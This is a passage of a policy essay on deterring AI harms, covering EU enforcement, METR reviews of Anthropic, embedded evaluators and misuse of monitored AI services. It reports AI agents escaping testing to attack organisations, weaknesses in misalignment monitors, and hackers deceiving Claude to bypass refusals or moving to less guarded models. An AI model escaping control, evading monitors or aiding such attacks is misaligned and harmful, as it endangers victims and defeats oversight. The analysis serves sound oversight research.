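A growing company therefore never pays as much as 3 percent of its current turnover. But if the Commission takes two years to decide, the largest fine is 9 percent of the company's turnover in the year of the offence, and 15 times the largest fine possible at first. A slow investigation could in principle deter such a company more than a quick one, but managers who believe the next few months will decide who leads the industry may not care much about a fine in two years' time.

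### The planned EU investigations

The Commission may soon test these powers on OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, an incident similar to OpenAI's. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, including whether the agents had attacked anyone in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

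OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before the Commission's powers began in August, so the incident isn't evidence that those powers fail to deter. The agents own nothing, so a fine could have influenced only the people who decided how securely to run the tests. If those people thought an escape was very unlikely, they may not have considered a fine.

The companies may also have a legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so legal experts have questioned whether the Commission can act. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

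The text of the Act partly supports each side. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which favours the Commission. The research exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world, but that rule seems to concern trials that a developer plans, and neither developer planned to hack anyone.

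If the exemption covers everything a company does before release, the Commission could not punish it for running dangerous tests carelessly. Companies would then have a reason to do their riskiest work before release, much as polluters in the United States chose to pollute on days when the monitors were off.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models and examines developers' safety claims, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. In March 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.) But METR found some of the supporting arguments weak. It was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without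 a major incident.

METR reviewed two versions of that report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to change the public version to resemble the second. An outside review can therefore accompany corrections to a company's account of its risks, though a better report does not necessarily mean a safer model.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.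 Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to suspect that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

This was a fairly quick review of Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. To its credit, Anthropic removed nothing and published criticism it could have suppressed. But if a company can veto reviews, the public can't judge its record from the published ones, because the worst might never be released. A developer that knows it can block a bad review also has less reason to fear one.

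For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much more access than for its previous review, including a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether they mattered to its findings, which makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result.

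In October METR reported that two outside testers had found new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company now monitors more of its training than it did when the testing began. This too looks like correction. Like police arrests, the findings that outsiders can count are mostly cases where deterrence failed.

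Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors can verify much yet. Companies do not make standard safety claims that an outsider could prove false, and no one has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A company can report good results on tests of its model's behaviour, but training may only have taught the model to pass them. Until AI auditors can define what they are measuring as clearly as tax auditors can define income, a developer has little reason to believe it would be caught, and that belief is the second condition for deterrence.

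### Unreleased models and other countries

Oversight that begins shortly before a model's release misses the period when only the developer is using it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable, called Model 2, was for internal use only. Anthropic also argues in the report that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through use inside the company. If that is right, checks before release focus on the less dangerous kind of use.

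A company could respond to strict checks by delaying a release and using the model privately to write code and do research. It would lose some sales, but it would keep its lead and might extend it. Under the US framework, the government would not see such a model until the company wanted to release it. California requires summaries that cover internal use, but the company writes them.

Regular assessments of a whole company would be harder to avoid in this way. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a trial assessment that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering the risks from AI agents that the companies were using internally. In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged periodic assessments of this kind much more promising than reviewing a single model at its release. All four companies took part voluntarily, however, and companies with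 a lot to hide are less likely to volunteer.

Moving abroad is harder. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it is based, and the fine depends on worldwide sales. A developer could release a model elsewhere first, or not sell it in Europe at all, but it would lose European customers while it stayed away. To escape American oversight, it would need to move researchers and data centres, and it might still need American chips. These obstacles are closer to Belgium's slow country roads than to Rajasthan's easy detours. They matter less for a small research team, whose work a company could do in almost any country.

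Restricting one developer may also help an unrestricted competitor, which criminologists would call replacement. If the most closely watched company slows down and a less careful competitor takes the lead, oversight will have changed the first company's behaviour without making the most advanced models safer.

Large companies can also try to avoid oversight by lobbying to change the law, an option car thieves don't have. An AI developer can ask Congress for a single national standard that overrides state laws. That standard could be stricter than the laws it replaces, or much weaker.

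### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company host embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan regardless of what its competitors did.

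In November Amodei proposed a law that would make such evaluators compulsory at the leading companies, along with risk assessments and outside testing. The government could block training that looked too dangerous. Amodei does not want a general pause, but a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The argument for on-site evaluators is strong in principle. They can see unreleased models and inspect every day, and they could also help competitors trust each other. A company that is willing to slow down if its competitors do needs to know whether they have slowed down, and it is more likely to believe an evaluator than a competitor's press release.

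Anthropic began the arrangement in October. 春夏冬 (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that six people from METR received nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. That removes the main weakness of the October review.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic does not answer all the objections in Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter article published a month before the arrangement began. Gyges argues that METR has too few people and is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Above all, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot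 end its supervisors' access.

METR can probably hire more people, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its lack of authority is a more serious problem, and only a law could solve it. Until then, Anthropic risks only embarrassment if it misleads METR. That may deter a company that markets itself as more careful than its competitors, but it would work less well on a company without that reputation.

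Amodei's November proposal has met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control, often by keeping out competitors. If complying with a law costs €10 million a year, a company with sales of €10 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its turnover on compliance, while one with sales of €100 million would spend 10 percent. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (June 2026) warned that even the voluntary federal reviews could come to favour established companies.

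Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies. California applies its main requirements only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei's plan would also restrict Anthropic, because the government could stop its training and make it wait before using its best model. If companies further behind did not have to wait, they could use the time to catch up, which a company trying to protect its lead would not want. If every company had to wait, their order would stay the same and the leaders would lose little.

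In reply to Calvin, Amodei listed other things Anthropic had done to its own disadvantage. It supported California's law when AI regulation was unpopular, delayed the release of Mythos and refused to sell to companies based in China. These examples make it harder to believe that Anthropic only wants rules that benefit it, though a company can sincerely want regulation and still try to shape it in its own favour.

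A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress gives critics better grounds for suspicion. According to Calvin, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely difficult for the federal government to block a company's systems. Mowshowitz thought some provisions were good but was not sure that passing the bill would be better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

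The accusation of capture fits that draft better than it fits the evaluators. Evaluators who work inside Anthropic and can publish without its permission make the company easier to embarrass, so a company that wanted to weaken oversight would be unlikely to start by inviting them in. But such a company would want to choose its own evaluators, and so far Anthropic has chosen the ones it works with.

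## Criminals and state-backed groups using monitored AI services

AI companies also monitor their customers. Programs called classifiers can block a request immediately or flag the account for investigators, who review the account's history and search for other accounts belonging to the same group. Besides closing the accounts, the company may warn the victims, other AI companies and the authorities.

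Companies need investigators because misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to criminals, and a classifier flags 95 percent of those accounts and 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 95 criminals and about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts deserves a ban.

Some investigations start with a tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a covert political campaign in Kenya that Anthropic found because OpenAI had passed on a warning, and a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that outside researchers had noticed first.

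The companies also publish reports on some of their cases. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Google has published a report on attempts to copy AI models. People who have never been caught can learn from such reports that somebody is looking for misuse, and also that some groups did a great deal of damage before anyone stopped them.

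### A Chinese espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, including finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting the stolen data.

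The group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, so the model's training to refuse harmful requests did not stop the attack. Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it went on for so long. The company then spent ten days tracing the operation and closing accounts as it found them. By then a handful of break-ins had succeeded. The hackers also seem to have given other teams their access to some victims' networks, and closing Claude accounts does not remove that access.

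Claude's mistakes also hindered the group. The model sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. This accidental protection will weaken as models become more reliable.

Anthropic did not report when the campaign began or whether the group came back. The monitoring had not deterred the group from starting. Either the hackers did not expect Anthropic to notice, or they thought the break-ins were worth losing some accounts.

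### Data thieves who worked in hours

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes several suspected affiliates. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another theft, from a software company, exposed the data of about 200 of its customers.

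Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the thieves, told the authorities and helped victims. It dates the report's cyber cases only to between December 2025 and August 2026, and does not mention whether these thieves returned. It reports that they used one victim's stolen access to Claude for roughly three weeks.

Three weeks is quick for a criminal investigation, but in one case the thieves went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban that comes weeks later can't stop such a theft. It only punishes the thieves by taking away an account, which is a light punishment because they keep the data.

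To deter thieves by denial, a company has to block the attack while it is happening. Guru, Moix and Klein reported in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026) that Anthropic had begun to do this on its most capable models, with safeguards that block requests for things like ransomware or mass data theft.

### Groups that came back or moved

A ban can also fail because a banned group returns. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

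Anthropic closed the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. The operator then routed biology questions to other models that were less likely to refuse them. Anthropic does not allege that the scientists meant harm, and similar research can help develop vaccines. But the case shows that a ban does little to hinder an organised group that wants to continue.

The table adds five cases from the same report and from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Two involve illicit distillation, in which a developer secretly trains its own model on a better model's answers.

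| Group | What the AI company did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, distilling Claude | Closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool |
| Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, distilling hacking abilities | Put stronger safeguards on Claude Fable | Zhipu gave up on Fable and used an older Claude model and a competitor's model |
| A bird flu researcher | Blocked high-risk biology on its stronger models | The researcher used two of the weakest Claude models |
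| A user linked to Chinese law enforcement, planning propaganda against Japan's prime minister | ChatGPT refused to help | The operation apparently went ahead without it |
| A consultant building a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Closed the account | The system continued to run on a local AI model |

Zhipu's switch away from Fable is the clearest case of deterrence in these reports. Its employees found that the model's safeguards were spoiling their results and moved to models they thought had weaker ones. Lütjens similarly left escorted convoys alone and sank unescorted ships.

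Displacement can still reduce harm if the alternative is less capable. Anthropic judged that the two weak models gave the bird flu researcher mostly clerical help, much less than its best models could have given. The company was assessing its own safeguards, but its judgment is plausible because neither model could do expert biology.

ChatGPT's refusal to help with the operation against Japan's prime minister achieved less. It did not even make the user wary of ChatGPT. The same user later asked it to edit status reports on the operations, which is how OpenAI learned that the plan had gone ahead.

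Banning a user does not disable tools the user has already built. The consultant had used Claude to design Mali's surveillance software, which did not need Claude to run. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had also built its own simulation tools before Anthropic closed its accounts.

### The people missing from the reports

All these cases come from companies describing people they caught. Anyone who stayed away because of the monitoring is missing, and so is anyone who misused a model without being noticed. The number of bans depends on both groups:

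bans = N × (1 − d) × c

Here N is the number of people who would misuse the service if it were unmonitored, d is the share of them that monitoring deters, and c is the share of the rest that the company catches. Three companies in very different situations could publish the same number of bans.

| | Would-be misusers | Deterred | Caught, of those who try | Bans | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
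| Company A | 1,000 | 0% | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| Company B | 2,000 | 75% | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| Company C | 8,000 | 50% | 10% | 400 | 3,600 |

Trends are just as hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second. But they chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so these are not a random sample even of the people who were caught.

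They conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Deterrence could also produce the same figures. If 33 of every 100 hackers are in the higher-risk group and monitoring scares off 41 of the other 67, the higher-risk share rises from 33 percent to 56 percent (33 of 59), even though no hacker has become more dangerous.

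A company could estimate how many misusers it misses by examining accounts at random, as the Danish tax authority did with taxpayers. The sample would have to be huge, because if one account in 10,000 is malicious, investigators would have to examine an average of 10,000 accounts to find one. It would be cheaper to hire testers to behave like criminals and count how many get caught, although real criminals may be better or worse at hiding than the testers.

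Outside tips allow another way to estimate how many malicious accounts exist, using a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose a company's own monitoring finds 300 malicious accounts, outside investigators independently find 40, and 10 accounts are on both lists. The company has found a quarter of the accounts the investigators found. If its 300 accounts are also a quarter of the total, there are about 1,200 malicious accounts, and 870 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because careless criminals are more likely to be on both lists.

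Measuring deterrence would require an experiment like Minnesota's audit letters. A company could show a prominent warning about monitoring to a random half of its new customers and compare how many in each half later misused the service. If each half had ten million customers and one in 10,000 misused the service without the warning, a difference between 1,000 cases in the unwarned half and 800 in the warned half would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment would measure only the effect of the extra warning, since professional criminals already know about monitoring.

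The experiment also could not show whether the missing 200 had given up or gone to another service. To find out, companies would have to compare records, and police would have to ask the criminals they arrest which AI models they used and which they avoided.

### What a delay of a few months is worth

Open-weight models are already good enough for some kinds of misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators are the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Monitoring commercial services can do little to prevent this use of open-weight models.

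Monitoring can do more about misuse that needs the newest abilities. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. So if a company releases a closed model with a dangerous new hacking skill in January, criminals may be able to download a similar model in July or August, and nobody can recall the copies.

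Monitoring therefore gives defenders time. Suppose the January model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders use it to find and fix them. The table shows how many would remain unfixed when an equally skilled unmonitored model appeared.

| Flaws fixed each month | Left after 3 months | Left after 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 850 | 675 |
| 100 | 700 | 350 |
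| 150 | 550 | 25 |

If defenders fix nothing, monitoring only postpones the attacks. Keeping victims safe for another few months has some value, but the criminals eventually find as many targets as they would have found in January. If defenders fix 150 flaws a month, they can fix nearly all of them during a delay of six and a half months. In practice, the last flaws would take longest to fix because many organisations are slow to install updates.

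Distillation can shorten the delay. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign between May and July 2026, and it says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train several of its Qwen models. A model trained this way can acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. By stopping distillation, a company may therefore limit misuse on services it cannot monitor.

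Some groups with a reason to hide use monitored AI services rather than wait six months for an open-weight model to catch up. OpenAI found two groups of Chinese accounts using ChatGPT to write propaganda about American technology policy, including posts blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. Chinese law enforcement's strategy favours running Chinese open-weight models on local computers, and OpenAI says in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it does not know why these groups used an American service instead. They may have found ChatGPT better or more convenient, and they had little to fear from a ban.

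### Blaming the right attacker

A company can close an account once it knows the account broke its rules, but punishing the people behind it requires knowing who they are. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives the example of Titan Rain, a series of attacks on American computer networks in the 2000s. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the attackers could have been Chinese civilians acting alone, or another country trying to make China look guilty.

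*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several attackers who each decide whether to attack a defender. After an attack, the defender sees evidence that may point to the wrong attacker, and it wants to retaliate only against the guilty.

Suppose that states A and B attack equally often, that the evidence points to the right one 70 percent of the time, and that the defender retaliates if it is at least 60 percent sure. When the evidence points to B, the defender is 70 percent sure and retaliates. Now suppose that A becomes more aggressive and is responsible for 80 percent of all attacks. If the evidence points to B, the chance that B is guilty is

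(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.37

The defender now suspects A, so B can attack without fear of retaliation, even though the evidence against B is as good as before. Baliga and colleagues find that, in general, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others look less suspicious and become more aggressive too. As Wolitzky told MIT News, a country that always blames Russia and China lets North Korea and Iran act with impunity.

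According to slides on the model published by NSI (2019), governments should aim retaliation at the attackers they are most likely to deter, who may not be the most aggressive ones. In the model, better technology for identifying attackers also does not always improve deterrence. For instance, a government that expects near-certain proof may stop acting on evidence that is merely good. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, an article for policymakers by Baliga and colleagues (2019), recommends aggressive retaliation when an attack's origin is clear and restraint when it isn't.

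AI is making it harder to tell who is behind an attack. A skilled attack on many targets used to suggest a government, because few others had the staff. Anthropic no longer considers skill a reliable clue. In one of its cases, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to break into at least 14 political and media organisations. But an AI company can sometimes read what attackers write to its model, and several Iranian propagandists named their employers while using Claude.

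### Why a ban barely touches a state

Even when an AI company correctly identifies a state-backed group, it has little to threaten the state with, because it can't arrest anyone or impose sanctions. Closing accounts deters a state only if it happens very quickly. If an account costs $50 to replace and provides $100 of useful work a day, the company has to close it within half a day. Alibaba's distillation campaign used its accounts heavily, collecting nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account.

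Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and close them all at once. This makes it harder to start again, but a state can still use its own model. Exposure may do more damage than the ban if it ruins an operation that depended on secrecy, though a government that already expects rivals to accuse it of spying will not much mind another accusation.

Governments can make stronger threats than companies can. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling that it can retaliate, even if it cannot always identify who attacked. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts how to make AI more secure, and a national deterrence strategy came out as the top priority. The strategy would target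 states that steal or sabotage AI systems, but a government could make similar threats against states that misuse them.

Contractors are easier to deter than the states that hire them. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news websites to the French advertising agency LKM Company, and traced a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections to a technology company in Istanbul. Businesses like these have owners, bank accounts and other customers, and they operate in countries with working courts. Punishing them would follow the advice to target those who are easiest to deter, though a government could replace a contractor with its own staff.

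### Keeping a model from most people

A company can avoid much of this by not selling a dangerous model to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders had these abilities about two months before the public did. If open-weight models take another six or seven months to match Fable, the defenders' head start will have been eight or nine months.

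Restricted access works by denial, like a locked display case. Because it does not require identifying the offender, it is better suited than a ban for use against state-backed groups.

One Russian-speaking criminal, who had previously stolen data from hotel booking companies, did keep trying. This person attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, seeking access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen methods, and all of them failed. Restricting access to the model did not deter the criminal from attacking, and other companies were hit, but it did prevent the criminal from reaching the model.

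Anthropic reports no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. This is weak evidence of deterrence, since the public could not use either model.

Every organisation with access is another possible target. If each has a 1 percent chance a year of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 percent with ten organisations and 39 percent with 50. A company that admits more defenders gets more software fixed but makes a leak more likely. Defenders who are left out, such as small hospitals and local governments, have to rely on others to find and fix flaws in their software.

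Anthropic has also begun to check who its users are. Security professionals can apply for permission to do work that looks the same whether it is meant for attack or defense. For advanced biology, Anthropic has concluded that only trusted users should have access, because a classifier can't distinguish someone redesigning a toxin to make a painkiller from someone doing it to make a poison. Proof of identity would not be enough, since the people in its biology cases were real scientists, so Anthropic would also have to decide which laboratories and governments to trust.
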